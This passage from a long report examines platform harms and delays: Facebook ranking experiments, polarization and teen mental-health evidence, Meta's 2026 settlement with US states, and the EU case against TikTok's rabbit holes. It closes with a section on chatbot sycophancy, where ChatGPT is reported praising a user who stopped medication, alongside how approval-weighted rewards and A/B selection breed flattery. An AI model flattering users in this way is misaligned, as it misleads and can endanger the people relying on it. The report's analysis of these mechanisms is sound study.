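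Bagchi and colleagues think the 24% may be too low, because false claims about the election probably surged in November, which would have hidden part of the improvement. The drop lasted until March, even though Facebook switched off the boost for high-quality publishers from December 10 to January 13, so that boost alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Courthouse News reported that the researchers responded in a letter to *Science*. Their original paper had already acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That acknowledgement is a fair defence of the experiment, because random assignment makes it a valid comparison with the feed Facebook was running that autumn. It is a weaker defence of broader conclusions about Facebook's algorithm. The finding on polarization has the same limit, since the researchers compared the chronological feed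 with one that Facebook had deliberately made safer for part of the study.

Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a later critique of the project, argued that a company that controls the data and has a stake in the findings is a poor partner for this kind of research. Academics publicly register their plans before an experiment, but the company can change the product partway through without telling anyone. Bagchi and colleagues proposed that platforms disclose major changes to their algorithms.

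### A correction undone and a monitoring tool closed

In January 2025 Meta reversed a longer-lasting correction, the reduction of political content in its feeds that it had begun in 2021. It said it would recommend more political content again on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and would end its US fact-checking programme. The reporter Shannon Bond said in a GBH broadcast (2025) that Zuckerberg consistently reacts to pressure from the public and from people in power. Facebook had introduced fact-checking under pressure after the 2016 election, and by 2025 it faced pressure in the opposite direction.

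Campaigners and small news outlets lost readers when Meta demoted political posts, which are not harmful in themselves. But Meta originally demoted them because engagement ranking handled sensitive subjects badly, and it did not publish an experiment showing that this was no longer true. If the problem has returned, a new delay in correcting it has begun.

Outside research has also become harder. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* lists Meta's closure of CrowdTangle in August 2024, about three months before a presidential election. CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered its replacement, the Content Library, mostly to academic and nonprofit researchers. The dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used had not been updated since 2022, so nobody could have repeated their analysis for the 2024 election.

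### Experiments without the platforms' permission

Researchers responded by building their own tools, often browser extensions that record or rearrange a feed before the user sees it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected about 20 tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Ten came from the top of the user's engagement-ranked feed and ten were the newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated the tweets without knowing which feed they came from.

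The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better overall, but liked the political ones less than the chronological feed's political tweets. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from tweets that users said they valued. That feed was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came mostly from leaving out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

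This audit is strong evidence about what Twitter showed people and how they felt immediately afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the feelings lasted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. For a week, a browser extension moved posts with at least four of these attitudes down one group's feeds and added more of them to another's. Two comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

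*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full results. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these shifts with about three years of the long-term rise in US polarization. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of reducing hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the effects were about the same size in opposite directions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so expectations probably don't explain the result.

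#### Three larger experiments published in 2026

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found a possible reason why switching an algorithm off does so little. In 2023, they paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations, while the views of people who switched the other way did not change. The first group had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and those accounts would still appear if they returned to a chronological feed. Most participants in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years, so switching it off might have come too late to change their opinions.

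Follows that persist after the algorithm is switched off explain only part of the Meta results. Switching the algorithm on did not change polarization on X either, so these follows cannot be why switching it off did not change polarization on Facebook. The people on X who started with the chronological feed had also chosen it themselves, and they may react differently from other users.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. Some of these rankings favoured posts that both parties' supporters would find valuable, and another added reliable news. Together, the alternative rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations.

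That is slightly less than the 0.031 from leaving Facebook in 2020, yet reports of the two studies describe one as an effect and the other as no effect, mainly because the statistical standards differed. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If none had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar shift, so a small effect is more likely than none.

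The effect might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants' friends, politicians and favourite publishers kept their old incentives.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders supply feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could build their own. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), they assigned each of 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post or share differently. The third feed demoted toxic posts and the most active posters. It reduced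 outrage, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed.

That third feed resembles "Sparing Sharing", the 2017 proposal to limit hyperactive users that Zuckerberg weakened before approving. The experiment makes the proposal look more reasonable, but it can't show what the full version would have achieved, because Bluesky's users lean left and its feed differs from Facebook's.

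| Experiment | Length | Effect on polarization | Effect on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | 3 months | None detected | Large fall in time spent |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | None detected, but more conservative opinions | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
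| Stray and colleagues: five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Per day, 22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X |

The last column bears on the argument that safer feeds reduce activity too much. Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed reduces activity a lot, but changing what the algorithm promotes may reduce it very little. People in the experiment by Stray and colleagues still reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

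### Adolescent mental health

None of these experiments settles the dispute over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. The Meta studies and those by Milli, Piccardi and Stray and their colleagues tested only adults. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argued in 2026 that social media harms enough adolescents to worsen mental health across whole populations. Many researchers studying the same data find effects that are small, mixed or impossible to separate from other causes.

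The dispute is about both whether the products harm a large number of teenagers and whether they caused the rise in adolescent depression since about 2010. In US government surveys, the share of adolescents reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% to 16% in a decade.

On the first question, Haidt and Rausch can cite what teenagers reported in Meta's surveys and the company's records of unwanted contact and harmful recommendations. Their best causal evidence comes from experiments in which people cut down on social media for several weeks, and from the gradual spread of Facebook across US colleges after 2004. Economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Because whole colleges got Facebook at once,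 the comparison also captures students' effects on one another.

The sceptics' best evidence is that the average associations are small. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The 2020 deactivation study fits this view fairly well. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram was not significant overall but was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations.

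Whether 0.060 is small depends on the question. Suppose depression means scoring above a cut-off on a bell-shaped scale, and 8% of teenagers do so. These are the results of shifting everyone's score:

| Shift towards depression (standard deviations) | Share above the cut-off |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.060 | 8.9% |
| 0.111 | 9.8% |
| 0.41 | 16% |

Among 10 million teenagers, the shift of 0.060 would mean about 90,000 more with depression, a serious public health problem, but it would explain only about a ninth of a doubling in depression. These figures could therefore support both the view that social media caused mass harm and the view that it didn't cause the trend.

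The figures could be too high or too low for teenagers. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own may lose touch with friends who stay, whereas if the whole class quit together, they might all be better off. Experiments in which people quit individually would then underestimate the harm. But expectation effects, the problem Meta raised about Project Mercury, would make them overestimate it.

The most useful evidence would come from randomly choosing whole schools to reduce social media use for a year and comparing depression rates, hospital visits and friendships. If use fell substantially and mental health did not improve, Haidt and Rausch should give up much of the claim about populations. If mental health improved by 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, the sceptics should accept that the individual studies had missed most of the effect. Australia's minimum age of 16, in force since December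 2025, is a rougher test because many children will get around the rule and other things will change in the same years. Each side should therefore say now what result it would count as evidence against its view.

### When doubt about cause could justify waiting

Platforms can reasonably point to doubt about cause when the alleged harm is a later change in someone's mood or opinions. In 2018 nobody could say with much confidence that Facebook's ranking increased polarization, and the best estimate in 2026 is still that the effect is small. There is similar doubt about whether social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. Studies of YouTube's users have found little evidence that it radicalized the typical viewer.

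For other harms, the message or recommendation is itself the harm, so a company only has to count how often it occurs. Instagram doesn't need an experiment on depression before restricting messages from strangers when 13% of its users aged 13 to 15 report receiving unwanted sexual advances in a week. Facebook didn't need to know whether its group recommendations changed anyone's politics before it stopped recommending groups that its own researcher had classed as extremist. Most of the longest avoidable delays at Facebook and Instagram involved harms of this kind.

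Body image falls in between, because Meta's surveys relied on teenagers' own judgment of what caused their feelings. A company can reasonably ask for better evidence than that, as long as it then collects it. Instagram could have shown fewer posts about appearance to a random half of the affected teenagers and surveyed both halves a few months later. When a harm was truly uncertain, the time a company took to run such a test is a fairer measure of its response than the time it took to change the product.

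## Lawsuits and regulators as a source of evidence and of change

A company that has tested whether its feed causes harm can keep the result private. Courts and regulators can force the company to hand it over and then to change the product. In the United States this has happened mainly through lawsuits against Meta, and in the European Union through an investigation of TikTok. Both have been slow and have led to quite different demands.

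### How private documents become public evidence

In a US civil case, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. Most of this process, called discovery, happens after the judge has refused to dismiss the case, and social media companies have two strong grounds for dismissal. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields them from most liability for what users post, and the First Amendment protects many of their decisions about what to publish. Plaintiffs have therefore mostly sued over product design, such as notifications and endless feeds, and over misleading statements about safety. That choice also limits the remedies, because a plaintiff who has avoided complaining about which posts a feed selects would struggle to get a court to change the selection.

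Under a typical protective order, a company can mark the documents it hands over as confidential, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may read a study years before parents or outside researchers can. Everyone else has to wait until a lawyer quotes it in a filing that the judge unseals, or until a witness discusses it at trial.

| Internal record | Date | How it became public | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
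| Presentation on teenage girls and body image | 2019 | Haugen's leak, September 2021 | About 2 years |
| Share of people who hid like counts | 2021 | Massachusetts lawsuit, 2023 | About 2 years |
| Slides on the Bad Experiences survey | Survey closed July 2021 | Court exhibit, January 2024 | 30 months |
| Project Mercury | Planning began in 2019 | School districts' brief, November 2025 | Up to 6 years |

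In these examples, legal discovery started later than the leak and was no faster. State attorneys general opened a nationwide investigation of Meta in 2021, the year of the leak, and sued in 2023, according to the news site CyberInsider. But lawsuits can reveal more than leaks. Haugen could copy only what she could open as a product manager, while lawyers can request executives' emails and question the executives under oath about what they meant.

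Companies can still withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are overusing this privilege. The judge in the states' case raised concerns about how Meta was handling the privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Discovery may also discourage research. An executive who has heard a plaintiff's lawyer read out an internal survey has a reason not to commission another. This is a serious problem, but requiring companies to study the harms would be a better response than keeping the surveys private.

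### The first verdicts

Families and school districts began suing social media companies in 2022, and a large group of states sued Meta in October 2023. The states argued that Meta had failed to invest in staff proposals to improve users' well-being, according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023). In response, Meta pointed to its existing tools for teenagers and their families, but hardly anyone used some of the optional ones. The school districts' brief became public in November 2025.

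Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. New Mexico, which had sued in December 2023, won $375 million. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by one young woman. Meta is appealing, so a higher court could still reduce or overturn an award.

These were small sums for Meta, whose 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion works out to $375 million roughly every 20 hours. They were much more worrying as precedents. New Mexico's verdict came to almost $180 for each of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents, a rate that would total about $60 billion nationwide. A thousand awards like the one in Los Angeles would add $6 billion.

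Damages make it more expensive for a company to leave its product unchanged, but they don't require it to make changes. In New Mexico, the court awarded damages and later ordered stronger protections for teenagers in the state.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. The trial was due to last through October, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). On August 26, in the trial's second week, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion. Texas made a separate deal worth over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

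The settlement also ended the testimony about two months early. It brought promised changes sooner than a verdict and appeals would have, but it kept the public from seeing the evidence that the rest of the trial would have revealed. Some of that evidence may still come out in the cases brought by individuals and school districts, who did not settle.

Meta agreed to limit how long teenagers can use its apps each day and to block their access at night. It will also restrict night-time notifications, prompt teenagers to pause, and hide like and reaction counts from them by default. It will expand parents' tools and ban certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalized.

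Meta had considered several of these measures years before the settlement. Instagram planned to launch hidden like counts in March 2020, 77 months before the settlement, and Zuckerberg lifted a temporary ban on cosmetic surgery filters in May 2020, 75 months before it. Both remedies were workable, and Meta could have adopted them without a lawsuit.

The chronological feed will probably do much less, because teenagers have to choose it, and only 0.45% of them chose the "Take a Break" reminder. Some may want a different feed more than they wanted a reminder to stop, but uptake would have to be many times higher for the feed to affect most teenagers.

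Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, objected that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and does not address the default algorithms that keep children on the platforms. Jain's criticism is mostly right about ranking but less so about the other terms, since hidden like counts and the night-time block don't require parents to do anything.

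#### Age checks

All of these protections depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required accuracy. If the software misclassified 5% of each group in a country with 10 million teenage users and 100 million adult users, 500,000 teenagers would get adult accounts, and five million adults would get a teenager's restrictions until they proved their age. This would still be a large improvement for teenagers, since 30 to 40% of them had registered as adults, according to an early internal estimate.

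ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* describes the settlement's numerical limits on errors, its rule on deleting data and its obligations that last a decade. In return, the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs to develop software that recognizes children under 13. Such software has to learn from data about these children, and US law restricts collecting that data without a parent's consent. Meta's duty to build and test a prototype within a year depends on this release of claims.

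#### The money that depends on rivals

About $12 billion of the settlement is guaranteed. Meta pays the rest only if its competitors accept similar terms. This conditional part is 30% of the total, or about $5.3 billion, according to a summary of Meta's account by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For Meta to owe it, YouTube and TikTok must each introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks, and pay an amount matching the 30%. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the competitors. If the conditions are met, Meta will also lengthen its own night-time block and tighten its daily limit.

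Meta argues that the protections will be truly effective only if its rivals adopt them too. The argument has some merit, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The arrangement also gives the states a strong reason to pursue the other companies. If YouTube and TikTok each paid $5.3 billion, triggering the release of Meta's $5.3 billion, the states would collect another $15.9 billion.

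However, Meta's stricter limits now depend on companies that did not sign the agreement. Meta would also save $5.3 billion if those companies refused, so its interest in their cooperation is mixed. The states could have required the stricter limits from a fixed date and made only the payments conditional, although Meta might not have agreed.

#### The auditor

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor to check whether Meta carries out the terms. The auditor can interview staff, examine systems, obtain the raw data and internal documents it needs, and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

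No outside researcher has had this kind of access to Meta. Academics in the 2020 election project worked with data the company prepared, and Béjar relied on test accounts when he checked Instagram's safety tools in 2025. An auditor could find out how many teenagers the age checks miss, or how often the night-time block fails.

The public may never see the audit reports, because the states apparently have to keep them confidential, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called the settlement weaker than his own state's result in an interview with Fortune (2026). He has a good case on publicity, because the New Mexico court ordered compliance reports that anyone can read. He also has a good case on money, because the guaranteed $12 billion comes to about $40 for each of the roughly 300 million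 people in the participating states and territories, compared with almost $180 in New Mexico. But New Mexico's money is less certain, because the state has to defend its verdict on appeal.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor evaluates Meta's implementation rather than harm. Meta could hide every teenager's like count and meet every target for age checks while teenagers received as many unwanted sexual advances as before. Repeating the 2021 survey every year would show whether these advances had become less common.

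Meta will also share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent, and these users may differ a good deal from other teenagers.

### Court approval and constitutional objections

Meta and the states argued in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) that the terms of their deal were fair and reasonable. The judge questioned the lawyers about the details and approved the deal on August 26, the day it was announced. The approval made it a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order.

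The First Amendment is the main constitutional obstacle to forcing a platform to change its feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression, but left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A state law banning engagement ranking would therefore face long litigation with an uncertain result. Meta avoided such litigation by agreeing to the terms.

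Meta's users did not agree to the settlement, and some of the objections to it concern their rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the extra choices for families but told Fortune that the settlement would subject everyone to invasive age checks. It also objected to limiting all children's access to content regardless of their individual needs. A 17-year-old who can't safely discuss their sexuality at home, for example, might rely on friends online late at night. The daily limit and the night-time block apply regardless of such needs, while hiding like counts doesn't restrict anyone's access.

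A company can accept settlement terms that a legislature could not constitutionally impose, often because a trial looks worse. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, therefore went too far in arguing that by asking a court to approve the protections, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, makes the more modest point that no party gets everything it wanted in a voluntary settlement.

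It is too early to judge whether Meta is complying with the settlement. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) promised changes within months, and the deadline for age checks is August 2027.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

European regulators can learn what a company knows without a lawsuit. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including how the design of their recommender systems affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The European Commission can demand internal documents and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual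 revenue.

In principle this stops companies from avoiding research to protect themselves in court, because failing to study a risk is itself a violation, but a company can still study the risk badly. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In the report, TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching videos on some themes may harm people's well-being even if each video follows the rules. It called this "Concentrated Content".

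TikTok rated that risk only as part of a broad category that also included overuse and social comparison. Before accounting for safeguards, it rated the category's severity as medium-high and harm as likely. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the overall risk from medium-high to medium.

The evidence for that reduction was poor. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against Concentrated Content, which it calls dispersion, spaces out videos that its rules permit. Removing every prohibited video would not stop a teenager from watching 50 permitted videos about loneliness in a row. TikTok also didn't say how much repetition it allows, and it measured how many people used its optional tools but didn't show whether the tools worked.

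TikTok could instead have reported how much dispersion reduced long runs of sad videos in its US control-group experiment.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok three months after Amnesty International published its first tests. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the investigation began on February 19, 2024, and covered addictive design, rabbit holes and minors who misstate their age from the start. The Commission has since issued three sets of preliminary findings, which are provisional views that a company broke the law. The company can contest them before a final decision.

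| Date | Subject | Months since opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 6, 2026 | Addictive design | 24 |
| July 24, 2026 | Minors' accounts | 29 |
| November 6, 2026 | Rabbit holes in the For You feed | 33 |

The European Commission's preliminary findings in February, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and suggested disabling some addictive features over time and enforcing real breaks. It challenged infinite scroll half a year before the US states left it out of their settlement. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

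In July the European Commission objected that adults could view minors' accounts on TikTok (ABC News, *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book*, 2026). It wants TikTok to make minors' posts visible by default only to people the minors have accepted, and to stop recommending those posts to other users. The Commission noted that an existing setting lets the For You feed recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone on TikTok. Instagram had made new accounts for users under 16 private by default five years earlier.

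The November findings bear most directly on ranking. Commission officials said they knew of no regulator that had taken this kind of action against an engagement-based recommender before. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the officials obtained internal documents and data but did not need the exact algorithm. They also analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm came from repetition.

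The Commission concluded that dispersing similar videos is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. In December 2021, almost five years earlier, TikTok had announced that it was testing ways to break up clusters of similar videos. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works.

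Outsiders can't yet verify the Commission's conclusion about TikTok, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That is a reasonable precaution during an investigation, and TikTok has the right to examine the evidence. But the Commission could publish its main results without revealing how it ran the test accounts. For example, it could report how many similar videos an account received in a row with and without pressing "not interested". Its conclusion is at least consistent with Amnesty's 2025 tests and the Washington Post's analysis of real users' histories.

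### The ranking changes the Commission wants

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, to stop relying on viewing time, and to make its controls easier to find. The effect on a ranking score is easy to work out for invented numbers. Suppose TikTok predicts how many seconds (t) someone will watch a video and the probability (e) that they would say they want more like it. The score is

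S = a·t + b·e

where a and b are weights. A sad monologue has t = 40 and e = 0.02, and a football clip has t = 20 and e = 0.10.

| Weights | Sad monologue | Football clip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0.01, b = 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| a = 0.01, b = 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| a = 0, b = 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With the first weights, the monologue ranks higher because the viewer lingers on it. The football clip ranks higher once b exceeds 2.5, even if viewing time still counts. This would help people who watch sad videos without wanting more of them.

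It would not help a teenager who does ask for more. The monologue would rank higher with all three sets of weights if its e were 0.12. TikTok would still need a working limit on repetition for that teenager. It would also have to collect more explicit answers or predict them from a sample of users, and the feed might become less accurate at first. Even so, the feed that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' stated preferences was less angry.

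In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The law's effect will depend largely on the word "solely". With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 in the example, the feed would take explicit preferences into account and still rank the monologue well above the football clip. A rule that set a minimum influence for explicit preferences would be harder to evade but also harder to write.

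### How long each route took

The table starts each lag with an early internal warning about the main harm in the case.

| Case | Warning to start of case | Start of case to result | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US states against Meta over compulsive use | 2018 survey to 2021 investigation: about 3 years | Consent judgment, August 2026: about 5 years | About 8 years |
| New Mexico against Meta over contact with strangers | Rosen's email, August 2018, to December 2023: 64 months | Verdict, March 2026: 27 months | 91 months |
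| European Commission against TikTok over rabbit holes | Staff presentation, 2020, to February 2024: 3 to 4 years | Preliminary findings, November 2026: 33 months | 6 to 7 years, with no final decision |

These totals aren't directly comparable because the results differ in kind. The states have an enforceable promise of changes, New Mexico has a verdict and a later court order, and the Commission has a provisional view. The private suits are not in the table because the Los Angeles verdict awards money to one person and does not order the companies to change anything.

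In both the New Mexico case and the TikTok case, more time passed before the case began than between its start and its result, so faster courts would have shortened only the smaller part of the delay. The authorities would have needed the evidence earlier to start sooner, but in 2018 and 2020 it was in internal emails and presentations. The DSA's annual risk reports could help authorities get such evidence earlier if companies have to support their risk ratings with measurements.

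The dates may also make legal action look slower than it was, because a company can change its product while a case is pending. Instagram announced Teen Accounts in September 2024, 11 months after the states sued. Meta had been discussing similar protections since 2019, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change, but they probably made Meta less willing to delay further.

The lag has not yet ended for TikTok. A fine could come in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). TikTok could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which might take several years.

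## Chatbots tuned on user approval

An AI chatbot writes its own replies instead of selecting other people's posts, but a company can tune it as it would a feed, using much the same evidence of what users approve of and whether they come back. This can teach the chatbot to flatter people, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as overly agreeable and as pursuing human approval at the expense of better answers.

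In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI took much longer to protect users who were becoming delusional, dependent or suicidal.

### How approval enters training and release decisions

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains new versions of its chatbot. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. People choose how much each signal counts, as they do with a ranking score.

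A simplified reward with two signals is

R = q + b·u

where q is a score for quality, u is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and b is the weight on approval. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply has q = 0.8 and u = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.6 and u = 0.9.

| Weight on approval (b) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
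| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

Training favours flattery when user approval has a weight above 0.5. Engineers can change a feed immediately by adjusting a ranking weight, but a chatbot keeps what it has learned until the company retrains or replaces it. A chatbot trained this way also flatters people who have never rated a reply.

Return visits can matter later, when a company chooses which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company made many candidates for each update, kept the handful that did best on intelligence and safety, and compared those in A/B tests.

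Choosing between versions of a chatbot by how often users return can increase flattery even if nobody intends it. Suppose a team tests five candidates whose flattery varies randomly around the current version's, with a standard deviation of one point. If the most flattering candidate brings people back most often and the team releases it, the new version will on average be 1.16 points more flattering than the current one. After five such updates, the chatbot would be almost six points more flattering than the original.

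OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. They often do, but a return for help with a spreadsheet and a return for praise each count as one visit, so the company can't tell from the metric which kind it is gaining.

### The April 2025 update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that answered most ChatGPT users by default.

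| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces a better personality |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | OpenAI monitors usage and complaints, and late on Sunday it edits the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation |
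| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The restoration finishes after about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second, longer explanation |

Users began complaining right away. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. When another wrote that they had stopped taking medication to pursue a spiritual journey, it said it was proud of them, according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior*.

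OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second explanation, it said it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

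The update had done well on OpenAI's tests of skills and behaviour, and people in a small A/B test had liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a competitor, Anthropic, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

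Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI said on May 2 that these testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. But if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI implied. Managers released the update because the A/B test had gone well, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

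The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. These changes address the failure fairly well, because the company had trusted its metrics over testers who turned out to be right.

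OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but a user who is slowly becoming delusional may be satisfied for months.

The rollback was also less complete than it seemed, because it removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of those updates, and OpenAI kept it because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

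### Warnings about users in distress

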